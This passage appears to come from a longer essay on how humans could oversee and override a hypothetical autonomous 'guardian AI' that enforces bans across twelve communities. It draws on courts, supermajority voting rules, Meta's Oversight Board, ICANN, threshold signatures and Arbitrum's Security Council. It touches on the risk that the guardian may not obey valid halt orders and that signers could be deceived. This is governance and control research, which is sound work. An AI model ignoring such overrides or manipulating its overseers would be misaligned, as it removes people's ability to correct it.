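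By 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and denying 31, according to a United Nations (2024) report. The figures in a United Nations (2021) report were 65 granted and 23 denied. Only six of the 14 cases decided between the two reports succeeded, compared with about three quarters of the earlier ones. The weakest listings may have come first, though 14 cases are too few to be sure. The overall success rate of 70% doesn't mean that most names on the list were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some may have cut their ties with al-Qaida after the committee listed them.

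The Ombudsperson has no enforcement power and issues no judgments, but the office's advice is hard to ignore because of the rule about what happens if the committee disagrees. The communities could protect a court's reversals in the same way, by letting each one stand unless all twelve communities reject it. As with WTO rulings, the community that won could then keep even a mistaken reversal in place by refusing to reject it. In the UN system, the right to refer a case to the Security Council reduces that danger but also gives powerful states another chance to keep a name on the list.

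The EU's judges had influence because the Security Council relied on others to carry out its sanctions. A guardian with its own machines does not need a community's banks or police. If a local court annulled the closure of the laboratory, the machines could keep it locked anyway, and nobody would have to negotiate with the judges. The communities would have to write judicial review into the guardian's constitution before switching it on, because their courts would have little power to obtain it later.

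### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is probably the best-known court-like body that oversees largely automated enforcement. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relies heavily on automated systems to find and remove posts that break its rules. Since 2020 the board, whose members include academics, journalists and a former Danish prime minister, has reviewed some of those decisions.

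Under a charter that Meta accepted, it must follow the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up. It can reject the Board's recommendations about rules and systems, but must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reported that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. But according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report*, published information showed that by August 2025 Meta had fully implemented only 60 of 317 recommendations and partly implemented 47, about a third in total. The report's headline figure of 74% also counts work in progress and work that Meta described as already under way.

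In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The annual report gives no overall reversal rate. However, 31 of the 65 were summary decisions, which the Board uses when Meta changes its mind after the Board selects a case, so Meta had conceded a mistake in at least 48% of the cases before the Board ruled. Appeals Centre Europe, a separate body, hears complaints from users in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) found that in the year to March 2026 it disagreed with the platforms in 59% of the disputes in which it could see the content, and in 52% of those about removed posts. These percentages don't measure how often moderation goes wrong in general, because users appeal against the decisions that seem worst to them and the Board selects difficult cases.

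Restoring one wrongly removed post does little if the system repeats the error. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules, and its software removes every matching copy. In a 2022 case, reviewers had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, so the software kept deleting it no matter who posted it. The Board urged Meta to remove images quickly from the banks when many users appeal successfully, and Meta later built a system to detect such cases. Meta could have refused this recommendation. A court overseeing a guardian should be able to make it correct repeated errors, at least by halting every ruling that relies on the same faulty evidence.

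The Board is also slow. It decides urgent cases within 30 days, but others can take most of a year, as Platformer noted in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. In the laboratory case, the guardian would have burned the stocks before even an urgent decision. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections, and against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Restoring an account after a protest or an election does not give back the audience it lost, and the Board warned that such errors can do irreversible damage to political participation.

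Meta also pays for the Board. It put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and later added $150 million. It cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a decision, but it can decline to give more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding that year, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases and questions. In May, Meta promised enough money to run the Board through 2028, but the Board did not disclose the amount. A trust like this protects the judges from punishment for past decisions, but they still have to consider whether Meta will continue to fund them.

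Meta made its largest recent changes without needing the Oversight Board's permission. In January 2025 it announced the end of professional fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later called the announcement hasty. In 2026 Meta began deploying more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. In September it announced tests of Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries. The Board was still waiting for Meta's criteria for judging the risks in each country, and it urged the company not to replace fact-checking with the notes. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that this might happen.

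Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, argued in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the Board's reviews keep human judgment in increasingly automated decisions. They do so in the cases the Board hears, but Meta chooses the systems that decide all the others. A guardian's builders could likewise let a court reverse individual closures while they rewrote the software that orders them. To prevent this, the constitution would have to guarantee the court's budget and jurisdiction, and let the court see any change that affects how the guardian decides cases.

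### Which powers a court can hold

A court is well suited to suspending a single ruling. It can act within hours through a duty judge, separate the reversible steps from the irreversible ones, and set an end date. It can also hold the power to reverse a ruling if the framework's bans are precise enough for judges to apply without inventing policy. The communities should be able to amend a rule they think the court has misread, but only for future cases, so they cannot take back a judgment from the community that won it. Canada goes further and lets its legislatures override courts on some constitutional rights.

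A court is poorly suited to suspending all enforcement. The judges in the laboratory case have heard from one community and the guardian's advocate, but a general halt would remove protection from eleven communities that had no chance to speak. If the evidence reveals a faulty sensor, the court could suspend for a few days the rulings that depend on it and refer the wider problem to a body that represents everyone.

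Letting judges change the rules or replace the guardian would give them the "will" that Hamilton thought they lacked. Judges who wrote a new ban on virus research could not neutrally hear a complaint that the ban was unfair. If they chose a new guardian, they would later have to rule on its mistakes, and each decision they reversed would be evidence that they had chosen badly.

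## A supermajority of communities as override holder

The twelve communities could vote on matters that a court is poorly suited to decide, such as suspending all of the guardian AI's enforcement or changing the rules, and perhaps on individual rulings too. Cautious founders would probably require a supermajority, so that an alliance of just over half the communities could not take control of the guardian.

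### Who votes, and how much each vote counts

The founders first have to decide what counts as a community. If each community has one vote, a country can turn one vote into four by splitting into four provinces and registering each as a community. Denying votes to all new communities would prevent this, but would also exclude people who use their right to leave and found a settlement elsewhere. The founders could protect new communities immediately but give them a vote only after, say, ten years, and let the parts of a divided community share its old vote. Even then, a persecuted group inside a community has no vote of its own, and the government that votes on its behalf may be the one persecuting it.

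They must also choose between equal votes and votes weighted by population. Suppose twelve communities have 100 million people in total: 40 million in the largest, 15 million in the second largest and 4.5 million in each of the other ten. If votes are equal and an override requires three quarters of them, nine small communities could override the guardian while representing only 40.5 million people. Weighting the votes at the same threshold would let the largest community block every override by itself.

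A double majority requires both counts to pass. If each threshold were three quarters, nine small communities could no longer override the guardian on their own, but the largest community could still block an override, and so could any four communities together. This would make the guardian harder to seize, but more of its wrong rulings would stand. The European Union reduces the power of its largest members by requiring at least four governments to block most decisions that need a double majority. Under that rule, the largest community would need three others to block an override.

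Barring the accused community from voting would follow the principle that nobody should judge their own case, but it would also make relief harder to get, because that community would vote to stop the guardian. With twelve communities and a three-quarters threshold, an override takes nine votes. It still takes nine if only the other eleven vote, since three quarters of eleven is 8.25, which rounds up. The accused community therefore needs the support of eight others if it can vote and nine if it can't. A neighbour that would take over the laboratory's vaccine customers has the opposite interest and should arguably stand aside too.

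Someone also has to call the vote. If only the guardian's operators can do so, a mistaken ruling may never be voted on. If any community can, the accused community can ask for a vote within hours, and it will ask whether or not it is guilty. Allowing only one vote per ruling, unless new evidence appears, would keep communities from using these requests to delay every closure.

### Nine votes or four

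Suppose the laboratory really does make vaccines, and an override needs nine of the twelve communities' votes. The laboratory's community needs eight others to vote with it. If four will oppose it regardless of the evidence, because they dislike its religion or sell vaccines themselves, it can get at most eight votes, including its own, so the override will fail whatever tests of the laboratory show.

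Lowering the override threshold to one third would let a community win with three supporters. But four communities that all run weapons programmes could then vote to stop the closure of one another's laboratories, and the ban would no longer bind any of them.

A count of votes doesn't show who is guilty, so no threshold can always let wronged communities save themselves while stopping guilty ones from protecting themselves. A wronged group of *m* communities can save itself only if the threshold is no higher than *m*, and a guilty alliance of *g* communities is stopped only if the threshold is higher than *g*. Both conditions can hold only if the guilty alliance is smaller than the wronged group.

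At thresholds between four and nine, the result depends on the uncommitted communities. Suppose each of them judges the evidence independently and is wrong 10% of the time. A guilty community has three loyal allies, which leaves eight uncommitted voters. An innocent one has no allies and four fixed opponents, which leaves seven.

| Votes needed to stop | Guilty community with three allies escapes | Innocent community with four opponents gets no relief |
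|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always | 0.02% |
| 5 | 57% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 52% |
| 9 | 0.04% | Always |

If all twelve voted on the evidence, a threshold of seven would produce either mistake in at most about one case in 2,000. Fixed loyalties make both mistakes far more common. Barring the accused community from voting does not solve the problem, since here it has the same effect as raising the threshold by one. With four votes needed, the guilty community's chance of escape falls from 100% to 57%, but a fourth ally would make escape certain again.

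### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general method for choosing a threshold in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They divided what a member of a group should expect to lose under each possible rule into two kinds of cost. "External costs" come from decisions that others make against the member's interests. These costs fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because the member can then block any decision. "Decision costs" are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These costs rise with the threshold, steeply near unanimity, because each member can hold out for most of the benefit. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two.

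As an invented example, suppose that a threshold of *k* votes out of twelve gives each community external costs of 5(12 − *k*) and decision costs of 5*k*²/16. The total is lowest at *k* = 8, where each is 20. If the external costs double, the best threshold rises to twelve, which is unanimity. If the decision costs double instead, perhaps because the machines will reach the laboratory within a day, the best threshold falls to four.

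Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should use different rules for different decisions. Members should want something close to unanimity before the group can take away their property or basic rights, but can accept a lower threshold for routine business. They found nothing special about a simple majority. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they observed that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

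Buchanan and Tullock's argument supports a high threshold for changing the minimal framework, since a new rule could make a community lose its religion or way of life. The argument applies poorly to stopping a ruling, because they assumed that the group does nothing until enough members agree, whereas a guardian acts until enough members agree to stop it. A unanimity requirement would let a community block an override that would expose it to a plague, but would leave it almost unable to stop a mistaken ruling. In a related criticism, the political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1975 that unanimity is best only if unwanted action does far more harm than a failure to act.

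Buchanan and Tullock also assumed that members don't know which side they will be on in future votes. They admitted that their theory has little relevance for a society with sharp religious or ethnic divisions in which one predictable coalition already has the advantage. Communities founded around religions could easily become such a society. They thought that coalitions would shift if people could move between groups, and the framework does protect the right to leave. But a family that moves does not change how either government votes.

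### Whom a supermajority protects

The political scientist Anthony McGann disputes the common defense of supermajorities as a protection for minorities. He argues that they protect only minorities that benefit from the status quo, meaning whatever continues if a vote fails. A minority that suffers under the status quo needs to change it, and a higher threshold forces it to find more partners.

One of McGann's examples, which has eight voters in three groups, can be adapted to the twelve communities. Suppose they form blocs of five, four and three. If seven votes are enough, any two blocs can win together, so the smallest bloc is as useful a partner as the largest. If nine are needed, the smallest bloc loses all its bargaining power, because the two larger blocs can rescue each other's laboratories without it, while it needs help from both to rescue its own.

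McGann also gives a general proof. Raising the threshold never shrinks the set of outcomes that a voter could not overturn even with willing partners, and it may enlarge that set, so the worst outcome in it stays the same or gets worse. A voter who knows nothing about the future and wants to avoid the worst possible result should therefore choose majority rule, the lowest threshold at which two contradictory decisions cannot both pass.

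The guardian's ruling stands unless the communities override it. McGann warns that supermajority rules can amount to hidden rule by whoever interprets the law, because the voters can seldom gather enough support to correct an interpretation. If the guardian gradually reads "pandemic weapons" to include ordinary vaccine strains, the communities will usually fall short of the nine votes needed to overturn that reading.

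An obvious objection to McGann is that minorities need the power to block. The protection he describes depends on shifting coalitions, in which communities that lose one vote can form a new majority by offering others a better deal. If seven communities share a religion and always vote together, they win every vote under majority rule, and the other five have nothing to bargain with. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt distinguish protections for individual rights and for ethnic, linguistic or religious groups from supermajority rules for ordinary laws. They argue that these supermajority rules protect the interests of a legislative minority but arguably not its rights.

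Both sides are right, but about different votes. A high threshold for changing the framework protects a minority that fears new rules, because the minority can block the change. If it fears the guardian instead, it needs a low threshold for stopping enforcement of a ruling. Belgium gives its language groups a limited blocking power of this kind. Three quarters of the members of either group in parliament can halt a bill that they think would seriously damage relations between the groups. The government, which has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, then has 30 days to respond.

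### Two European voting rules

The EU has tried both a high threshold for stopping enforcement and a low threshold for raising an objection. Its Council, where national governments vote, once had to approve each step against a euro country that borrowed too much. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended stricter measures against France and Germany. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. Together with Italy and several other governments, they denied the measures the required two-thirds majority.

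In 2011 the EU reversed the default for fines. A fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country now takes effect unless a "reverse qualified majority" of the other euro governments rejects it within ten days. That majority must include 55% of those governments, representing 65% of their people. The accused government has no vote. This rule closely resembles a guardian whose rulings stand unless a supermajority objects. It is less extreme than the WTO rule, under which only a consensus can reject a ruling.

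The rule made fines hard to block, but when the EU revised its budget rules in 2024, no country had ever paid one for an excessive deficit. In 2016 Spain and Portugal became liable for fines, but the Commission recommended setting them at zero, and the governments let that stand. The same year, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained its leniency towards France by saying "because it is France". Governments could no longer easily protect one another in the vote, so those that wanted protection had to seek it from the Commission. Communities that couldn't outvote a guardian would likewise have more reason to influence the people who maintain its software.

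The EU's "yellow card" gives national parliaments eight weeks to object that a proposed law would do something better left to individual countries. Each country's parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two. If objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for some police and justice laws, the Commission must review the proposal. It can then keep, amend or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons.

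Parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, over Monti II, a proposal on the right to strike. Objections came to 19 of 54 votes, one more than necessary, and the Commission withdrew the proposal. It disagreed with the parliaments about the principle but accepted that the proposal lacked political support. But the Commission kept its proposals after two later yellow cards. A smaller group of countries eventually adopted the first, a 2013 proposal for a European public prosecutor, and the second, a 2016 proposal on workers posted abroad, became law in 2018.

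Monti II needed the consent of every government in the Council, so any one of them could have vetoed it anyway. The law on posted workers needed only a qualified majority, and the objectors, mostly from central and eastern Europe, lost. The yellow card seems to have worked when the objectors could also have vetoed the proposal. Four communities that could only ask a guardian to think again would be in a weak position because they would have no such veto. Their objection would therefore have to halt the machines for a fixed period.

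### ICANN's Empowered Community

ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. The US government oversaw part of this work until 2016. When it withdrew, ICANN's bylaws gave a new body, the Empowered Community, the power to hold the board to account. The Community's five participants have equal weight and represent the organisations that distribute internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .uk, the groups concerned with generic domains such as .com, ordinary users, and governments.

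The governments' committee, the GAC, lists nine powers of the Empowered Community, including rejecting budgets and ordinary bylaw changes, approving or refusing changes to the fundamental bylaws, removing one director or the whole board, and starting a binding independent review. According to BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member*, most rejections and a recall of the whole board need support from four of the five participants, with no more than one objecting. Rejecting an ordinary bylaw change usually takes three. The governments may not vote when the other participants challenge the board for following the governments' own formal advice.

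Getting to a vote is also difficult. According to guidelines from the GNSO, the participant for generic domains, an individual who wants to recall the board must first petition one of the five participants under that participant's own procedures. If that participant accepts the petition, most contested actions need a second participant's support before there can be a public discussion and a final decision.

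ICANN's Empowered Community has approved what the board wanted more readily than it has opposed the board. Its first decision was to approve a new oversight committee that the board had already endorsed, according to Domain Incite's *Empowered Community makes first symbolic exercise of power*. In 2025 the users' committee tried and failed to challenge the board over a review that the bylaws require. Domain Incite called this the first attempt by any group to use the community's powers against ICANN. Another attempt, to reject an ordinary bylaw change, expired in June 2026, according to ICANN's published correspondence. BTW Media reported that it had not found a second supporter. When Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute* appeared, the community had also never brought an independent review, even though ICANN would have to pay for it.

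This record could mean that the board behaves well because it knows the participants could remove it, or that the participants cannot realistically act together. One challenge ended before any vote on its merits because it lacked a second supporter. Under a similar rule, a community without allies could not get a hearing for its laboratory, so the accused community should be able to call a vote by itself.

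### Canada's five-year override

Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the "notwithstanding clause", lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature, acting alone, set aside certain rights that courts would otherwise protect, including freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. This takes only an ordinary majority. The override expires after five years, but the legislature can renew it any number of times, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Notwithstanding Clause* explains. Legislatures cannot use the clause to override the right to vote, minority-language education rights, or mobility rights, which include a citizen's right to leave the country.

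Legislatures have used the clause 26 times since 1982. Quebec accounted for most of the early uses, and the clause was then rarely used for three decades. Five provinces have used it 12 times since 2018. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency override powers tend to become normal and expand. The Canadian record fits that warning only since 2018. Many of the provincial leaders who demanded the clause in 1981 wanted elected legislatures to have the last word, and did not regard it as an emergency power.

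Quebec used the clause in 2019 to protect Bill 21, a law that bars certain public employees, including teachers and police officers, from wearing religious symbols at work. The Supreme Court of Canada largely upheld the law on 27 November in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Six of the seven judges found that Quebec had used the clause validly. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature needs neither an important objective nor an earlier court decision to use it, according to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). The court struck down a ban on face coverings as it applied to members of Quebec's legislature, because it violated democratic rights, which the clause cannot override.

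Four of the seven judges also said that a court may declare that a law violates rights even when the override keeps it in force. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis reasoned that such declarations tell voters how their representatives are overriding rights, as Mach (2026) reports in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*. The court made no declaration about Bill 21. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the four opinions settle the question, because some of those judges would have struck down the law on other grounds and did not need to decide it. One of the four has since left the court. In March 2027, nine judges will hear a Saskatchewan case on the same issue, about a law that requires parents' consent before schools use a pupil's preferred pronouns.

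The expiry date is meant to put each override before the voters, since a Canadian legislature must face an election within five years. But Quebec has already renewed its override once, and most of its voters do not wear religious symbols to work. An expiry date gives little protection to a minority that loses every vote. Canada also has a list of rights that no legislature can override, which protects such a minority better. The twelve communities could copy it by letting no vote override the right to leave, so that people who keep losing votes can at least go elsewhere.

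### A lower vote to pause, a higher one to reverse

Like a panel, the communities could make suspension easier than reversal, for example by letting four votes delay the burning of the virus stocks for two weeks. Four guilty allies could use the same power, but the laboratory would stay locked, and they would gain only two weeks if renewing the suspension required new evidence.

Suppose independent tests during the delay reduce each uncommitted community's error rate from 10% to 2%. If reversal takes seven votes, an innocent community with four fixed opponents would then fail less than 1% of the time, instead of 15%. A guilty community with three allies would win a reversal in about one in 2,400 cases. If reversal takes nine votes, or three quarters, the innocent community would still always lose, because it could get at most eight votes even with perfect evidence. Three quarters is therefore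 a poor threshold for reversing a single ruling. It is a reasonable one for changing the framework or replacing the guardian, because a majority could otherwise impose its own rules on everyone.

Suspending all enforcement needs more than four votes, or a small alliance planning an attack could switch off everyone's protection. Requiring seven votes, and ending any suspension automatically after a few days, would make that harder without letting a minority keep a broken guardian running. The delegates would need standing authority to vote within hours, because the machines can act faster than twelve governments can consult their parliaments.

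Even with the low threshold for suspension, an innocent community must find three others that will act on little evidence. Reversal takes seven votes, so if six communities oppose the innocent one unconditionally, it will fall one short even with the support of the remaining five. A community that unpopular can win only if the decision goes to a body that doesn't take instructions from its neighbours.

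## A council whose members each hold a key

A small council of individuals could give an unpopular community a fairer hearing, if its members take no instructions from the twelve governments. Each member would hold a cryptographic key, and the guardian AI's machines would halt only if enough members used their keys to approve the order. Checking such an order requires only arithmetic, so a simple device outside the guardian can do it.

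### Splitting a secret between three people

The device would rely on digital signatures. An order is signed with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to sign new orders, so the machines need to store only the public key. The harder task is to let any seven of the twelve members use the private key together while preventing any six from doing so.

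Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a solution in 1979. In its simplest form it uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, while one point leaves the line free to tilt. Suppose that any two of three members should be able to recover the secret number 7. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which has the secret as its height at *x* = 0. The arithmetic works like a clock with eleven numbers, from 0 to 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. Each member receives one height:

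- Member 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Member 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Member 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

Between members 1 and 2, the line moves from 10 to 2, a change of −8, or 3 on the clock. The two members subtract that change from member 1's height to find the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Member 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line of some slope connects each of the eleven possible secrets to a height of 10. Real keys are numbers with more than seventy digits, which rules out guessing. To require *k* members instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

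### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's method suits a secret that people expect to need once, such as the key to a backup. A council that overrides a guardian several times a year would have to reassemble its key each time, and the computer that did so could keep a copy. Whoever controlled that computer could then issue orders alone.

Threshold signatures avoid this because each member uses a share to make only part of the signature on one order. Suppose signing means multiplying the order by the key, and the order to halt the laboratory's closure is the number 5. The whole key would give 7 × 5 = 35, which is 2 on the clock. Member 1, whose share is 10, instead calculates 10 × 5 = 50, which is 6, and member 2, whose share is 2, calculates 2 × 5 = 10. Anyone can then double the first part and subtract the second to get the same signature, 2 × 6 − 10 = 2, without anyone assembling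 the key. In this toy version an outsider could recover the key by dividing 2 by 5, so real schemes replace multiplication with an operation that no known computer can reverse in practice. The members can also create their shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the key.

In many of these schemes, the finished signature does not reveal who took part. That protects members from revenge, but it also lets them avoid answering for a bad decision. Alternatively, each member can hold a complete key, and the device can count valid signatures until it reaches the threshold. This leaves a record of who signed, which seems worth having for a council that can halt enforcement.

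### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves only that somebody used a key. The checking device cannot distinguish a member who agrees with an order from one whose children are being held hostage, and it would accept an order that all seven signers had been deceived into signing. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page on which its staff approved transfers. The required number of staff gave genuine signatures, but they were approving something other than what their screens displayed. A council that read its orders on screens supplied by the guardian could be deceived in the same way. Its members would need their own equipment, and each order should name the ruling, the machines it halts and the date it expires.

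Keys can also be lost or damaged. Suppose each key has a 3% chance a year of this happening, and nobody replaces any. After ten years, a council that needs nine of twelve keys would have a 39% chance of being unable to act, while one that needs seven would have about a 7% chance. Regular use would reveal the losses, but somebody must then have the authority to issue new keys, and a person who can do that alone can fill the council with allies.

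Whether the guardian obeys a valid order is a separate problem, which no signature can solve.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

Volunteers have helped guard a key of this kind since 2010. Browsers use the domain name system to find which computer to contact for a web address, and digital signatures make it possible to check that nobody has altered the answer. These signatures form a chain that ends in a single root key. ICANN and its affiliate PTI keep copies of the key at Culpeper in Virginia and El Segundo in California. Four times a year, usually alternating between the two sites, they hold a filmed ceremony in which they use the root key to sign the working keys for a coming quarter.

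IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen "cryptographic officers", seven for each site, and seven others who hold shares for recovering a backup. People directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, which maintains the root's records, may not serve. The seven officers for the Virginia site come from seven countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka.

At least three officers must attend each ceremony, according to slides by Filip, who is one of them. Each has a metal key to a deposit box with a smart card inside, and the box also needs a key held by the ceremony's administrator, according to Stackscale. Three of the seven cards activate the device that contains the root key, and the officers do not carry pieces of that key. The device never connects to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with it, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public*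 (2025).

The known failures have been mundane. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that maintenance staff found a fault in a safe's security mechanism on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California. A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). The safe was open by Saturday, when Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the ceremony would begin within hours. Users noticed nothing because the existing signatures remained valid for weeks.

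The pandemic then kept the officers from travelling. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). One plan was for staff to force open the deposit boxes (InfoQ, 2020). Eventually, four officers sent in their metal keys and staff stood in for them (Digital Watch, 2020, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*). For that ceremony, the organisation that the officers are supposed to check held one more credential than the ceremony required.

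The officers cooperated willingly, and nobody seems to have objected. But a guardian's operators would also be the obvious stand-ins for an absent council, which needs to be independent of them above all. Outside deputies are safer, and IANA now lists twelve. The 2020 ceremony also produced signatures for nine months instead of three. Signing far in advance protects a system against absences, but it weakens the officers, because a refusal to sign has no effect until the existing signatures run out.

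Changing the key is harder than changing its holders, because computers all over the world have to accept the new one. ICANN postponed the first change from October 2017 to October 2018 after data suggested that many network operators were not ready, according to BTW Media. By April 2025, during preparations for the second change, about 90% of the systems that check these signatures had accepted the new key, according to LACNIC. If a tenth of a guardian's drones missed such an update, they would reject every later order from the council as a forgery.

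The root key officers witness a routine and confirm that everyone followed the script. They never have to decide a question such as whether a laboratory is making vaccines. Their record is good evidence that scattered volunteers can look after a key for sixteen years, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well they would use one in a dispute.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

The Security Council of Arbitrum has to make contested decisions. Arbitrum One is a "rollup", a network that processes transactions cheaply and settles the results on the Ethereum blockchain. Its software moves money whenever an instruction satisfies the rules, and no clerk can refuse. Rollup councils are the closest working example of people overriding an automatic enforcer, although the enforcer controls only entries in a ledger.

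The council has twelve members, and nine must sign an emergency action. Holders of Arbitrum's token elect the members in two groups of six, so a single election cannot replace everyone. Under the constitution adopted in 2023, no more than three members should come from the same organisation, and nine members can remove a colleague. Voting power depends on the number of tokens held, so a rich buyer can acquire influence over who holds the keys. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former Arbitrum worker, puts participation in Arbitrum's governance at about 10%, which would reduce the number of tokens such a buyer needs.

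In April 2026 somebody stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and moved part of it to Arbitrum. Late on 20 April, New York time, the council froze 30,766 ether worth $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). That was about a quarter of the loss. Nine of the twelve members approved the freeze, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026). Police had given the council information about the thief's identity, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026).

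The word "freeze" understates what the council did. Its own notice, Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), sets out the steps:

1. The council replaced part of the software that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate any sender.
2. It used the function to send a transfer that appeared to come from the thief.
3. The network obeyed, and moved the money to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it.
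4. The council restored the original software.

All four steps took place as one operation, so nobody else could use the function in between.

Replies to the notice mostly praised the result but disagreed about the power used to achieve it. Supporters argued that the money would have been gone before a full vote could finish. One of them, Robby Greenfield, also pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate anyone, and that nothing in the software limits this to recovering stolen funds. Others asked who may request such an action, and what would stop the council from repeating it in a less clear case. Another supporter described the power as narrow, since the council only froze the money and left its release to a vote.

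Greenfield's description is more accurate. The council restrained itself, but the nine keys gave it control of the software, and it could have done many things besides the freeze. In the terms used for the guardian, the council had the power to replace the system and used it to suspend a single transaction. The freeze can be a success for safety and still show that Arbitrum is centrally controlled.

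A guardian's designers could separate the two powers by building the device that checks the council's signatures to pass on only one kind of message, an order to halt a named ruling until a given date. Even someone who stole twelve keys could not then use them to send a drone anywhere. But the council could not repair faulty software either, so some other body would have to hold that power.

### Reducing the council's powers in stages

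L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) describes how a rollup can hand power over from people to software. L2BEAT, a group that monitors rollups, grades them on who could overrule the code:

| Stage | What people can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | A few operators are in full control |
| 1 | Apart from bugs, only people who control at least 75% of the council's votes can block a withdrawal for good or push through a false one |
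| 2 | The council can act only on errors that the blockchain itself can detect, and users get at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted change |

Arbitrum's threshold of nine out of twelve members is exactly 75%. An example of an error Stage 2 allows for would be two proofs that are both accepted as valid but contradict each other, since at least one must be wrong.

L2BEAT warns that the stages measure independence from people rather than safety, and that a team could easily launch a dangerous Stage 2 project with untested code. Buterin wrote in February 2026 that progress to Stage 2 had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected", as ForkLog reported. Founders who promise that a guardian's council will give up its powers once the system has proved itself should expect similar delays, which council members may not try to shorten.

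When should a council give up its powers? Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, treats this as a calculation. He assumes that each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which means both signing wrong orders and failing to sign right ones. At Stage 0, four of seven members can overturn the software whenever they like, so the system fails when four are broken, which has a probability of 0.27% however good the software is. At Stage 1, six of eight must agree. If the software fails with probability *p*, the whole system fails with a probability of about

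0.0381*p* + 0.0000234

The first term covers cases where the software fails and at least three members are broken, leaving too few to correct it. The second is the chance that six or more are broken and can impose a wrong answer on software that works. In this simple version, the council has no role at Stage 2, so the probability of failure is just *p*.

| Chance that the software fails | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
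|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

Buterin's formulas imply that full control by the council is safest only if the software fails more than about 7% of the time. Between 0.0024% and 7%, the council that needs six of eight members to agree is best. Below 0.0024%, that council adds more risk than it removes. A guardian that gets 5% of its rulings wrong is in the middle range, and the six-of-eight council would cut its failure rate to 0.19%.

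These thresholds depend heavily on how reliable and independent the members are. If each member fails 30% of the time, which may be realistic for people judging a laboratory on disputed evidence, the council helps only when the guardian is wrong in more than about 2% of cases. Buterin stresses that members may also collude, or that the same threat or hack may compromise several of them. If one cause makes all eight fail together in one case in a thousand, the guardian error rate below which the council does more harm than good rises from 0.0024% to about 0.11%. He concludes that Stage 0 is almost never justified, and that moving to Stage 2 too early is also a mistake, especially if the work takes effort away from improving the software.

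With a threshold of six, six people may not sign in time. Buterin addresses this by letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others gather. Applied to a guardian, this would let any single member suspend it, with a limit on repeated use.

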